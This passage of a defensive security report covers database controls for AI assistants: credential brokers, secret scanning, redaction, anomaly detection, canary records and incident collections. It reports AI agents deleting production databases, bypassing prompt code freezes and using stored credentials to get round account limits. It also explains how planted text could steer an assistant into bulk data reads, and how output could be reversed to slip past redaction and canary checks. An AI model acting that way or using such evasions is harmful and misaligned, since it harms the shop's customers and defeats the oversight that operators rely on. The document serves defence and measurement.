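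3. The broker verifies the signature and checks that this agent may run sales reports for this user. If not, it refuses.
4. The broker proves its own identity to the vault and requests a login for the read-only role `manager_assistant`. The vault issues a credential that expires after 15 minutes.
5. The broker logs in, runs the query in a read-only transaction with the usual caps, and closes the connection.
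6. The broker returns only the rows, or an error without connection details. It logs the user, task, query and credential number where the assistant cannot read them.

An assistant that never receives the password cannot reveal it, even if a product description tells it to. According to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, traceability should also improve when a client obtains a token as needed and keeps it in a vault. Trend Micro calls passing credentials through the client the safest method in theory, provided developers implement it correctly.

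A broker still runs every query that its rules permit. If it logged in with the privileged role from the Supabase demonstration, an attacker could get the stored tokens without stealing a login. Planted text could make the assistant request them, and the broker would return them as rows.

The broker also needs to prove its identity to the vault. A cloud provider can vouch for the server the broker runs on, which avoids keeping another password in a file. But anyone who can run commands on that server can request new credentials the same way, and the credentials' short lifetime then gives little protection. A coding agent should therefore not run on the broker's server.

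Putting many credentials behind one service makes it a bigger target. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery.ai, which hosts connectors for other developers. The flaw exposed a token that let anyone holding it run code on more than 3,000 hosted connectors and reach the keys of thousands of customers. The shop's broker should be able to request only the few roles its assistants use, so that a break-in does not also expose the administrator's password.

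### A standing password and a 15-minute token

A program can request a temporary token and use it instead of a password to log in to Amazon's hosted databases. AWS's *Connecting to your DB instance using IAM authentication* states that the database refuses the token after 15 minutes. The table compares the shop's shared password with such a token for the role `manager_assistant`.

| | Shared owner's password | 15-minute read-only token |
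|---|---|---|
| What a thief could read | Every table | Orders and products |
| What a thief could change | Any row or table | No table directly |
| How long a thief could log in | Until someone changes the password | Up to 15 minutes |
| What happens to an open session afterwards | It continues | It continues |
| What else stops when staff revoke access | The assistant, two colleagues and the nightly script | That agent's task |

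AWS explains that the token has no effect once the connection exists, so a thief who logs in before the token expires at 15 minutes can keep using the session afterward. Network rules that accept connections only from the broker would stop a thief connecting from anywhere else from using the token.

Fifteen minutes is also long enough to copy a small table. At 100 megabits per second, the shop's half-gigabyte customers table would take about 40 seconds. That table is safe because the token's role cannot read it, and the time limit adds almost nothing. Time matters more for the 1.2 TiB of orders, which would take about 29 hours to copy at the same speed. A thief would have to keep a session open for that long or repeatedly steal new tokens, which would give staff more time to notice.

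AWS also limits token authentication to 200 new connections per second, and suggests reusing open connections when a program needs more. An assistant that sends a few hundred queries an hour is far below this limit. On a busier system, reused connections would stay open after their tokens expired.

### Identity, rotation and revocation

The shop should replace its shared account with separate ones for the managers' assistant, the support chat, the nightly script and each colleague, so that staff can disable one after a leak without stopping the others.

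Rotating a credential replaces it with a new one, and revoking it makes it stop working. Companies often postpone both. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. GitGuardian says teams leave them alone for fear of breaking something. HashiCorp's *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl and how attackers exploit them* describes how automated build systems copy secrets into scripts, settings and logs until nobody can replace them quickly.

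A routine rotation can avoid an outage if the old and new credentials both work for a while. PostgreSQL allows only one password per role, so the shop would create a second login role with the same privileges and move the nightly script to it. Once logins under the old role stop appearing in the log, an administrator can disable that role.

After a leak, the shop should disable the old credential first, even if something stops working. Staff then need to end open sessions, because those sessions stay connected after a PostgreSQL password change. They can also revoke the role's privileges, which affects open sessions too.

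Deleting a secret from a file does not revoke it. Version control keeps the earlier copy, and HashiCorp warns that a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) can keep a deleted secret in an older layer. GitGuardian found credentials in publicly exposed stores of these images, and in several cases they still worked after the owner had closed public access.

### Secret scanning

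Scanners use two main kinds of detector to find secrets. A specific detector recognises one provider's format, such as a fixed prefix followed by 40 characters. A generic detector looks for random-looking text in a suspicious context, such as after the word "password". Some scanners then test whether the secret works on the service it belongs to.

The best time to scan code for secrets is before it leaves the developer's computer. Since May, GitHub (2026) has let coding agents scan their changes through its connector before a commit, but someone has to ask the agent to do it. GitHub's push protection blocks uploads in which it recognises a secret, whether or not the agent has scanned them, although an organisation can let users bypass the block. GitGuardian thinks push protection is probably one reason the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable. It adds that keys from new companies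 go undetected until scanners can recognise their formats, as 113,000 DeepSeek keys did in 2025.

Coding agents also leak fewer secrets than they used to. In August 2025, GitGuardian counted 31 secrets per 1,000 public commits written with Claude Code, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as for people. At that rate, a team that makes 1,000 commits a month would still leak a secret roughly every two or three days.

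Database passwords are hard to detect when a person chose them. A password made of a word followed by a year, for example, has no special format and doesn't look random. Testing whether a secret works does not solve this, because GitGuardian has no such test for 46% of the secrets it rates as critical. In its data, 1.3 million secrets could not be tested, including 17,000 critical ones. A team that fixes only confirmed secrets would leave all of these in place.

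Scanning code also misses secrets kept outside it. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies in 2025 came only from tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while trying to fix an urgent problem. If the shop connects its assistant to the staff chat, the assistant can read any passwords pasted there.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in showing that leaks are common, though it is open about how noisy detection is. Its counts can't be used to work out what share of secrets the scanners catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. A company can estimate that share for its own scanner by planting fake passwords in test files, log entries and chat messages, and counting how many the scanner finds.

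### Redaction

Redaction replaces a secret with a placeholder before the text reaches the model or a log. The broker can redact its own credential more accurately than a general scanner can, because it holds the exact password and can search every result and error message for it, even if the password looks like an ordinary word.

Tokens stored in the database are harder to redact, because the broker has to recognise them by their format. An assistant that writes SQL, possibly prompted by planted text, can have the database return a token backwards or in halves across two queries, and the scanner's pattern may not match either form. Redaction can also remove legitimate data. If the shop's courier uses long random tracking numbers, a generic detector might replace them all, and the support chat could no longer tell customers where their parcels are.

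The shop can exempt the tracking-number column from the generic detector, but it should still search that column for the broker's own password. The assistant's role does not need to read the table of stored tokens, so the shop should not rely on redaction to protect that table.

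## Detecting suspicious query patterns

A query can satisfy every permission and limit and still be part of something harmful. For example, text planted in a product description could make the managers' assistant page through yesterday's orders, 50 at a time. Each query would be read-only, stay under the byte and row caps, and read a table that the role may read, so only the series of queries would look wrong. Detection software searches the query log for such patterns by comparing an agent's current activity with its usual activity.

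### From log to response

The process has four steps:

1. The connector or gateway logs each query with its time, user, agent and task, and adds the size of the result and the bytes scanned when the query finishes.
2. Software extracts features from the entry, which are properties it can count or compare.
3. It checks the features against a fixed rule or a baseline, a record of what is normal for that agent, job and time of day.
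4. If the difference is large enough, it alerts a person, slows the agent down or blocks it.

| Feature | What it could reveal in the shop |
|---|---|
| Tables and columns | The support chat's account reading the table of stored tokens |
| Rows returned | A bulk scan |
| Bytes scanned | A runaway query |
| Query shape | A kind of query that the agent has never sent before |
| Rate | A loop |
| Sequence | A read from a private table followed by a write to a support ticket |

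A query's shape is its SQL with the values replaced by placeholders, so lookups of order 5821 and order 5822 have the same shape.

The log has to link each query to a user and a task, or one agent's odd behaviour will be hard to distinguish from everyone else's activity. Giving each agent its own identity, as Google Cloud advises, helps with this. The assistant must not be able to edit the log, and the shop should restrict who can read it, because the SQL often contains customers' names and addresses.

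### A rule and a score for the shop

One morning, the connector logs these queries from the managers' assistant:

| Time | Task | Query shape | Rows returned | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | 881 | Total amount per day between two dates | 31 | 5 GiB |
| 10:14:40 | 882 | All columns for one day, 50 rows from a given position | 50 | 3.4 GiB |
| 10:14:41 | 882 | Same as above | 50 | 3.4 GiB |
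| ... | 882 | Same, once a second | 50 each | 3.4 GiB each |
| 10:15:00 | 882 | Same, for the 21st time | 50 | 3.4 GiB |

A simple rule would alert when one task returns more than 1,000 order rows within an hour. Task 882 passes that limit with its 21st query, 20 seconds after its first. The task budget of 400 GiB would have let it continue to about 5,900 rows.

The rule is easy to understand and test, but someone has to pick the threshold. An agent that reads 900 rows an hour never triggers the rule, yet collects 21,600 rows a day. The shop could add a daily limit to catch this.

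The limit for a statistical score comes from past behaviour instead. Suppose that between 10 and 11 a.m. on the last nine workdays, the assistant returned 20, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 80 and 400 order rows. The 400 came from a manager checking disputed refunds. Today the assistant returned 300.

The median of the nine counts is 50. Their distances from the median are 30, 15, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10, 30 and 350, and the median of those distances is 10. This second median is called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The score is:

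0.6745 × (today's count − median) / MAD = 0.6745 × (300 − 50) / 10 = 16.9

The constant puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations for data that follow a bell curve. Using the mean (87) and standard deviation (118) instead, today would score only 1.8, because the one busy day inflates both figures but barely changes medians.

*Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases* (Kamra, Terzi and Bertino, 2007) used this score to measure how far a query was from its group's typical query, and flagged anything above 1.5 in either direction. In the shop, that threshold would also flag the ordinary days with 20 and 80 rows, which score 2.0 in absolute value. A threshold of 5 would flag only the day with 400 rows, which was a false alarm.

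The score fails when nearly all past values are the same, because the MAD is then zero. This happens in the support chat, where almost every session reads one customer's records. Kamra and colleagues switch to the mean and standard deviation in such cases, but here a fixed rule works better, with an alert for any session that returns a second customer's data.

### Earlier research on database access

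Researchers were profiling database users long before AI assistants existed. Kamra and colleagues describe an earlier system, DEMIDS, which used audit logs to learn which columns each user normally read together. They preferred one profile per role, because a large organisation has too many users to profile individually and many of them rarely send a query.

One detection system reduced each query to its command, the tables and columns it displayed, and the tables and columns in its conditions. A classifier then estimated which role was most likely to have sent the query. If a different role had sent it, the system raised an alarm.

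For example, suppose 60% of the shop's queries come from the support chat and 40% from the managers' assistant. Only 0.1% of the chat's queries sum the amount column, compared with 50% of the managers'. For such a query, the classifier multiplies 0.6 by 0.001 to get 0.0006 for the chat, and 0.4 by 0.5 to get 0.2 for the managers. If the query came from the chat's account, the higher score for the managers triggers an alarm. With more features, the classifier multiplies in a probability for each one, treating the features as independent within each role.

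Kamra and colleagues tested a classifier on 8,368 real queries that eight applications had sent to a database with 130 tables. To create anomalies, they relabelled normal queries as if another application had sent them. The classifier missed 2.4% to 2.6% of these but raised false alarms on 17% to 19% of normal queries. Its features did not include the amount of data read, so the test couldn't show whether it would detect an application reading far more of its usual data.

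*Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a later thesis, makes the same criticism of existing real-time detectors. They could detect when a user accessed unusual tables and columns, but not when the user retrieved more data or accessed it more often than usual, so the thesis tracks users' actions over time. *Responding to Anomalous Database Requests* (2008) focused instead on the response, adding a policy language to PostgreSQL for choosing one according to the type of anomaly.

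### Canary records

A canary record, also called a honeytoken, is a fake record that no legitimate task should read. An article published by Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for a nonexistent patient named John F. Kennedy. An employee who opens the record is probably looking through files without permission, and the hospital can detect this without a baseline of normal activity.

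The shop could add 100 invented customers, called canaries, each with a unique email address, and have the connector search every result for those addresses. The managers' assistant has no access to the customers table, and each support chat should see only one real customer, so if a canary turns up in a result, one of the shop's other controls has failed.

Canaries work best against bulk scans. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) gives a formula for planted credentials that also applies to canary records. If a thief picks one item at random from m real and k fake ones, the chance of picking a fake is k / (m + k). The chance of detection is lower if the detector sometimes misses. With 100 canaries among a million customers, the chance of hitting at least one canary is about 0.01% for a single random record, about 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. If the shop spaces the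 canaries evenly by customer number, any run of about 10,000 consecutive customers contains one.

Catching small thefts requires many more fake records. *WiP: Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn more by misusing loan requests. When 20% of the requests on the list were fake, the researchers detected all of the misused loans. The shop would need 250,000 fake customers to reach that share.

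Canaries can also cause false alarms. In the mailing-list post *RES: Honeytokens and detection*, Paes de Barros (2003) warned that any application that selects a whole table can set off the alarm. Counting all customers also reads every canary, although the result is a single number. The shop should therefore trigger the alarm only when a canary appears in a result, and it should exempt its backups. It should also avoid fake orders, which would distort the sales figures.

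An assistant can evade the search by having the database return the email addresses spelled backwards, as it could with redaction. Placing a fake access token in the table of stored tokens partly closes this gap. If a thief tries to log in with it, the alarm is triggered regardless of how the token was copied out.

### How agents change the baseline

Baselines work well for software that repeats the same few queries, but agents write new queries for each task, and many of those queries are not meant to produce the answer.

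In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 model working twice on each of 22 tasks that required combining data from two databases. They labelled what the model was doing at each step.

| Activity | Average per task | Average per task with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring specific columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Attempting part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
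| Attempting the whole query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All SQL queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

More than half of the queries were exploration, and only about a tenth were attempts to answer the whole question. A thief would also start by looking through unfamiliar tables, so a rule against it would flag ordinary work. The exploration came mostly early in a task but continued throughout, so a detector cannot simply ignore the first few queries.

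The hints, which told the agent such things as which column held the relevant information, cut its queries by 18%. The shop could describe its tables in the assistant's prompt, which would save money and make the remaining exploration easier to notice.

Agents also repeat work. When Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues had GPT-4o mini attempt each question in a benchmark 50 times, often less than 10% to 20% of the pieces of work in the query plans were distinct. A detector that checks for many similar queries in a short time would flag these attempts, even though repeated attempts can be a normal way to improve accuracy.

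Refused tool calls are common. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports 14,008 of them in 8,199 runs, about 1.7 per run, mostly with small models that people can run themselves. An alert for every refusal would therefore produce constant noise, but a refusal for a table unrelated to the task is more informative.

It is less clear how useful new query shapes are as a warning sign. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes agents that send many tiny exploratory queries, each touching new columns or tables, so almost every query would look new. But *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) generated over 20,000 questions with matching SQL for 376 database designs and found that a few hundred templates covered the vast majority. These findings are compatible if the detector ignores table and column names. Query structures then soon become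 familiar, but the detector can't distinguish counting orders from counting stored tokens. The shop could track structures and table names separately, and treat a new table as more suspicious than a new structure.

### Alert arithmetic

Harmful queries are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's assistants send 10,000 queries a day, five of them harmful, and the detector catches 95% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 105 alerts a day, of which about 100 would be false.

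| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per day | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |
| Share flagged | 95% | 1% | |
| Alerts per day | 4.75 | 99.95 | 104.7 |

About one alert in 22 is real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take one person nearly nine hours a day, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would find only one more harmful query every four days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one harmless query in 2,100.

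The shop can also reduce alerts by scoring whole tasks instead of individual queries. At 12.67 queries per task, 10,000 queries make up about 790 tasks. If the five harmful queries belonged to five different tasks, and the detector was as accurate on tasks as on queries, it would raise fewer than 13 alerts a day, of which 4.75 would be real.

This requires a detector that evaluates the task as a whole. Grouping the existing alerts by task would barely help, because a harmless task of 12.67 queries has a 12% chance of containing at least one false alarm. The shop would still have to check about 94 harmless tasks each day.

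Scoring the whole task can also catch slow leaks. Chauhan and Revankar built 50 artificial conversations in which an agent gave away a credential a little at a time. A running total detected attacks that a check on each message missed. The test was small, and Chauhan and Revankar describe it as preliminary.

### Tests of statistical detectors

In *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection*, Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues (2025) updated the approach of Kamra and colleagues. They trained small language models to recognise which user had written a query and flagged any query that seemed to come from someone else. The users were simulated, and none was an AI agent.

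The results depended heavily on the amount of training data. On the longer queries, the DistilBERT model caught 43% of the anomalies when trained on the smallest set, and only 34% of its alerts were correct. With 11 times as much data, it caught 94%, and 96% of its alerts were correct. A newly installed assistant has no query history to train on. The share of correct alerts would also be much lower in the shop, because anomalies are rarer there than in the test.

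Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured detectors by the share of attacks they found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. The test simulated a large company with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Signatures, which are fixed descriptions of known bad events, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and they found none within the limit of ten. A system that combined weak signals about linked accounts and machines found 71% within the same limit.

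At first, none of the systems that kept to such a limit detected reads of whole database tables. Each read appeared in only one log, so there was nothing to combine it with. Canale then added a baseline for the number of rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for copying between servers. These detected 29 of the 39 cases of bulk copying without adding false alarms. Baselines that did not account for the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 cases of unusual copying between servers.

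This is useful evidence for the shop, whose nightly script reads far more than the managers do. But Canale wrote the baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so the baselines may do less well on other attacks. The simulated company also had complete logs. On a real set of login records, the systems found the staged attacks within the limit only once.

*TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal order of an AI agent's tool calls and checks new runs against it. It outperformed general language models on its own benchmark, which covers many kinds of tool calls, not only database queries.

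### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a query's purpose as well as its size. It might notice that a request for customers' telephone numbers has nothing to do with a report on March sales. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes a design in which one model writes the SQL and a second checks it against the user's permissions before it runs. LangShield's guard reads the query's results instead.

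*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared rules with language models on 540 test conversations about databases. In the harmful ones, the user tried to work out protected information from several innocent-looking questions. For example, someone who isn't allowed to ask which students have a learning disability could ask for all the students who don't have one. The table also shows how many false alarms each method would raise on the shop's 9,995 harmless queries at the same false-alarm rate.

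| Method | Harmful conversations caught | Safe conversations flagged | False alarms per day in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that monitor execution | 33% | 13% | 1,250 |
| Rules that analyse the SQL | 66–92%, depending on the attack | 40% | 4,000 |
| GPT-4o, judging the question first | 69% | 9% | 930 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reviewing finished SQL | 73–93%, depending on the attack | 90% | 9,000 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for this task | 85% | 16% | 1,570 |

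The small Qwen model flagged nearly everything, so its high catch rate is misleading. None of the methods had a false-alarm rate near 1%. The shop would probably see fewer false alarms than the table shows, because Liu, Chen and colleagues made some of the safe conversations by slightly altering harmful ones. The models are also old, and current ones may do better.

Two newer tests used system logs instead of SQL. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), the best language model caught 45 of 51 anomalies and raised two false alarms on 24 normal cases. Wazuh, a widely used rule-based monitor, caught 16 and raised one false alarm. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) shows that such results can depend on how the log is split. A model found all four cases of data theft when it read the log 1,000 lines at a time, but only two when the pieces were shorter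 or longer.

Statistical detectors suit the first check because they are cheaper and faster than language models. In Canale's test, they cost less than $0.0003 per million events, while a language model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost $0.0008 to $0.009 for each alert it reviewed. At those prices, using a model to review all 10,000 of the shop's queries would cost $8 to $90 a day and delay every query. Reviewing only the 105 alerts would cost less than a dollar.

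But a reviewing model can also dismiss real attacks. In Canale's test, language models removed about 90% of the false alarms but left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks without an alert. At those rates, the shop's 105 alerts would shrink to about 13, of which roughly three would be real, and people would miss one or two more harmful queries each day.

Canale reduced this loss by restricting which alerts the model could dismiss. The riskiest alerts went straight to people, and the model could close others only when it was highly confident. With Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the complete system kept alerts for 61% of all attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Over three simulated periods, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision, but it dismissed four of 23 in three further periods.

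### Alerting, slowing down and blocking

An alert helps only if someone can act before the damage is complete. In the shop, task 882 triggers the rule after 20 seconds, when the agent has already read 1,050 order rows. If the connector only sends an alert, the agent uses up its task budget less than two minutes after it started, having read about 5,900 rows. If the connector also slows the agent to one query every 30 seconds, the agent reads about 1,000 more rows in the ten minutes a person might take to respond. If the connector blocks the task, the agent reads no more rows.

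A person cannot respond in time to stop a table from being dropped. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a detector monitoring database queries would have missed it because the agent sent its request to the hosting company.

Before a query runs, the connector has only the SQL, the agent's history and an estimate of the query's size. It can see the number of rows and any canaries only afterwards. To block a query based on these, the connector can check the result of a read before returning it, but it has to finish checking a write before it commits the transaction.

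False alarms do more harm when the system blocks queries. At the 1% rate, the shop would block about 100 harmless queries a day. Some agents would rewrite the query and try again, which would add more unusual entries to the log. The shop should block automatically only on signs that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as a canary in a result or a second customer's data in one support chat. For a high statistical score, it is better to slow the agent down and alert someone.

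There seem to be no published field data on how often detectors catch harmful queries from AI agents on live databases. A company can estimate its own catch rate by staging harmless attacks, such as an attempt to copy out test records. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, though. If the detector flags 20 out of 20 staged attacks, its true catch rate for attacks of that kind could still be as low as 86%.

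The estimate also applies only to the kinds of attack the company thought of. In Canale's simulation, rules tuned to reduce false alarms caught 85% of attacks of types that existed at the time of tuning, but only 22% of attacks of types that Canale added later.

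## What incident records show about how often controls work

To work out a control's catch rate, a company needs to know how many harmful actions the control stopped and how many it missed. To judge whether the control is worth using, the company also needs to know how many harmless actions it blocked. Public records mostly cover only the misses that somebody noticed and published.

### The missing denominator

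Suppose a collection lists 100 losses that got past the same kind of control, but not the total number of attempts. The catch rate is 1 − losses / attempts, so the control could be poor or excellent.

| Harmful attempts | Losses reported | Share of losses reported | Actual losses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | All | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | All | 100 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 | One in ten | 1,000 | 90% |

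Trends are just as hard to interpret. If agents make 5,000 harmful attempts one year and a control catches 98%, 100 succeed. If they make 20,000 attempts the next year and the control catches 99%, 200 succeed. Incident reports double even though the control's miss rate has fallen from 2% to 1%.

Blocked queries are rarely reported because customers and journalists have nothing to notice. If the shop's database blocks a DROP TABLE, the only trace is an error message and a line in the log. The shop has no loss to explain and good reason to keep the log private. Even a real loss can stay out of the public record if the shop quickly restores the data from backup.

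Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 disclosures involving AI agents and similar systems in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and checked each for a safeguard and whether it had worked. In 390 of them (80%), the sources did not give the outcome. Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported" and warn against using any of their counts to estimate how well controls work. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it had little to gain from this warning.

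The registry's total of 487 incidents can mislead, because researchers found 285 of them by looking for flaws or staging demonstrations, and only five of those 285 harmed anyone.

### Four collections

Four other collections are larger or better known. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases of damage without an attacker. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found 698 incidents in posts on X. The AI Incident Database collects reports of all kinds of harm from AI, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers news stories automatically. The Incident Database's size in the table comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which used a copy from 17 June.

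| Collection | Sources | What it includes | Entries | Share involving databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | Other incident collections, research, the security press and online forums | Harm to organisations from AI systems, without an attacker | 188 | Not given |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Screenshots and shared chats on X | Evidence that an AI system acted against its user's intentions or hid something | 698 | Not given |
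| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports and editors' own research | Harms and near harms from AI | 1,505 | Not given |
| OECD | News articles | Harms, and events that could plausibly lead to harm | About 17,600 | Not given |

#### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean, select and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage, including the 188 without an attacker.

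The published categories add up to 218, which does not match that total: 59 access-control failures, 22 exposures of data or secrets and 137 cases of real-world damage. Some cases may appear in two categories, or the categories may include attacks, but the article does not explain the difference. It also gives the number of data exposures as 18 in one place and 22 in another.

The largest group within real-world damage in Cyera's count is 65 deletions. These include deleted databases, files, code and cloud resources, with no separate figure for databases. StackGen, another company that sells software for running computer systems, searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, Channel Dive reports. Because nine is a minimum, it does not contradict Cyera's 65, but neither figure comes with a list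 of cases to compare.

Some of the 188 may also be duplicates. Halamish and Tokarev describe three separate runaway loops that each cost $47,000, which seem more likely to be retellings of one story than unrelated loops with the same bill. The article also reports that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had recovered the data a month before the article was published.

Cyera sells products that address these risks, so a high case count helps its business, though that does not make the cases false. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) used the same theme to promote the launch of one of these products, Agent Guardian.

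#### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned both AI and a problem and contained an image or a shared chat. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with two human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other.

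The study was about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its user does not share, so the scoring instructions told the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which lowered their scores. An assistant that omits a WHERE clause by mistake should not qualify, though it could still empty a table. The study describes agents deleting production databases but does not count these cases.

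Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first check grew only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting. They acknowledge that measuring how often models misbehave would require knowing how many times a model could have misbehaved but did not.

#### The AI Incident Database

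Editors' choices strongly affect what enters this database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries added to it from May to July. After noticing manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched for earlier cases there and added a group of them. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

Only 11 of the 148 entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. One of these involves a production database, but a ransomware operator used a language model to attack it, so the case provides little evidence about accidents caused by a company's own assistant.

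Searching the database for "agent" would also miss cases, because titles do not always mention an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* therefore also searched for incidents involving 98 named products. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X.

#### The OECD monitor

The OECD's total is the largest because its monitor includes hazards as well as harm. Its entries for September 2026 include a warning from China's minister of state security and a United Nations official's call for regulation. Software writes the summaries and classifications, and it misclassified PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, under real estate. The monitor records the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but not which controls were in place.

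One entry can also represent hundreds of cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for the entire Centre for Long-Term Resilience study. A later update from the same project has a separate entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which covers more than 300 incidents reported in July. Halamish and Tokarev drew on both the OECD's records and the AI Incident Database, so adding the collections together would count some events several times.

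### Sorting the database cases by control

Incident reports need to be checked for accuracy before the cases are sorted. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to compare 253 reports with the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two involved a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

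Of the incidents that met the study's rules, 72 caused real harm, and 62 of those (86%) had no attacker. This supports the view that accidents deserve as much attention as attacks, though the count may miss more attacks than accidents because attackers may keep their successes secret.

Six database cases have enough published detail to sort by control, and earlier sections cover five of them. In the sixth, reported by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a coding agent had to create a demonstration account. It used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the production database, bypassing the application's limits on free accounts.

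| Case | Type of failure | Absent control | Control bypassed or misconfigured | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Harmful write | Separate production database | Code freeze in the prompt, bypassed | Rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Harmful write | Protection against deletion | Backups deletable from the same account, misconfigured | Snapshot held by AWS |
| PocketOS | Leaked credential and harmful write | Delay on deletions through the API | Prompt rules, bypassed; token with broad permissions, misconfigured | Backups held by Railway |
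| Personal website, July 2026 | Harmful write | Separate test database and narrow role | None reported | Backups, for most of the data |
| Billing databases | Runaway calls | Effective spending limit | None reported | None reported |
| Demonstration account | Leaked credential and harmful write | Not reported | Limits on free accounts, bypassed | None reported |

All four effective controls restored data after the damage. This doesn't show that backups work and preventive controls fail, because a deletion stopped by a narrow role would have caused no loss to report and would not be in the table. None of the six cases is a bulk scan either, perhaps because copying data leaves the database unchanged.

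Halamish and Tokarev describe only two of their 65 deletions in any detail, PocketOS and a wiped Windows drive. The other 63 probably include some of the cases in the table, but they cannot be classified from the article, and the number that involved databases is unknown.

### Company logs and surveys

A company's own logs contain the refused queries that public records leave out, but no operator of database assistants seems to have published such logs with refusals of harmful and harmless queries counted separately. Even a complete log would not directly show what share of harmful queries the controls stopped, because someone would still have to find the harmful queries that the controls allowed.

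Suppose the shop's assistants send 300,000 queries in a month and the controls refuse 3,000. Staff review every refusal and find 60 harmful queries and 2,940 false blocks. They also check a random 1,000 of the 297,000 allowed queries and find nothing harmful. With a sample of that size, up to 0.3% of the allowed queries, or about 890, could still be harmful. The controls could therefore have caught anywhere from 6% to 100% of the harmful queries. Checking 10,000 allowed queries and again finding nothing would raise the lower limit only to about 40%, and staging attacks would measure the catch rate with much less work.

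METR, an evaluation group with some access to companies' internal information, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Companies shared two of these anonymously, and the others came from METR's own tests and from public documents. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But METR did not run a monitor on the cases to see how many it would catch, and an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more severe incidents.

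Surveys of practice are weaker evidence. In *Poll*, Sutter reports regularly hearing from companies whose agents had deleted production data or caused outages by using too many resources, and asks readers whether they have seen AI agents do harm. People who have seen a failure may be more likely to answer. Even a representative sample would not measure how often failures happen, because someone who saw one failure in a million queries would give the same answer as someone who sees one every day.

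Halamish and Tokarev likewise cite conversations with customers as evidence that companies under-report access failures and data loss. The claim is plausible, but it concerns unseen cases and comes from a company that sells to those customers. Researchers can measure how many harmful actions a control stops by running tests in which they know all of those actions beforehand.

### A test of roles, filters and backups

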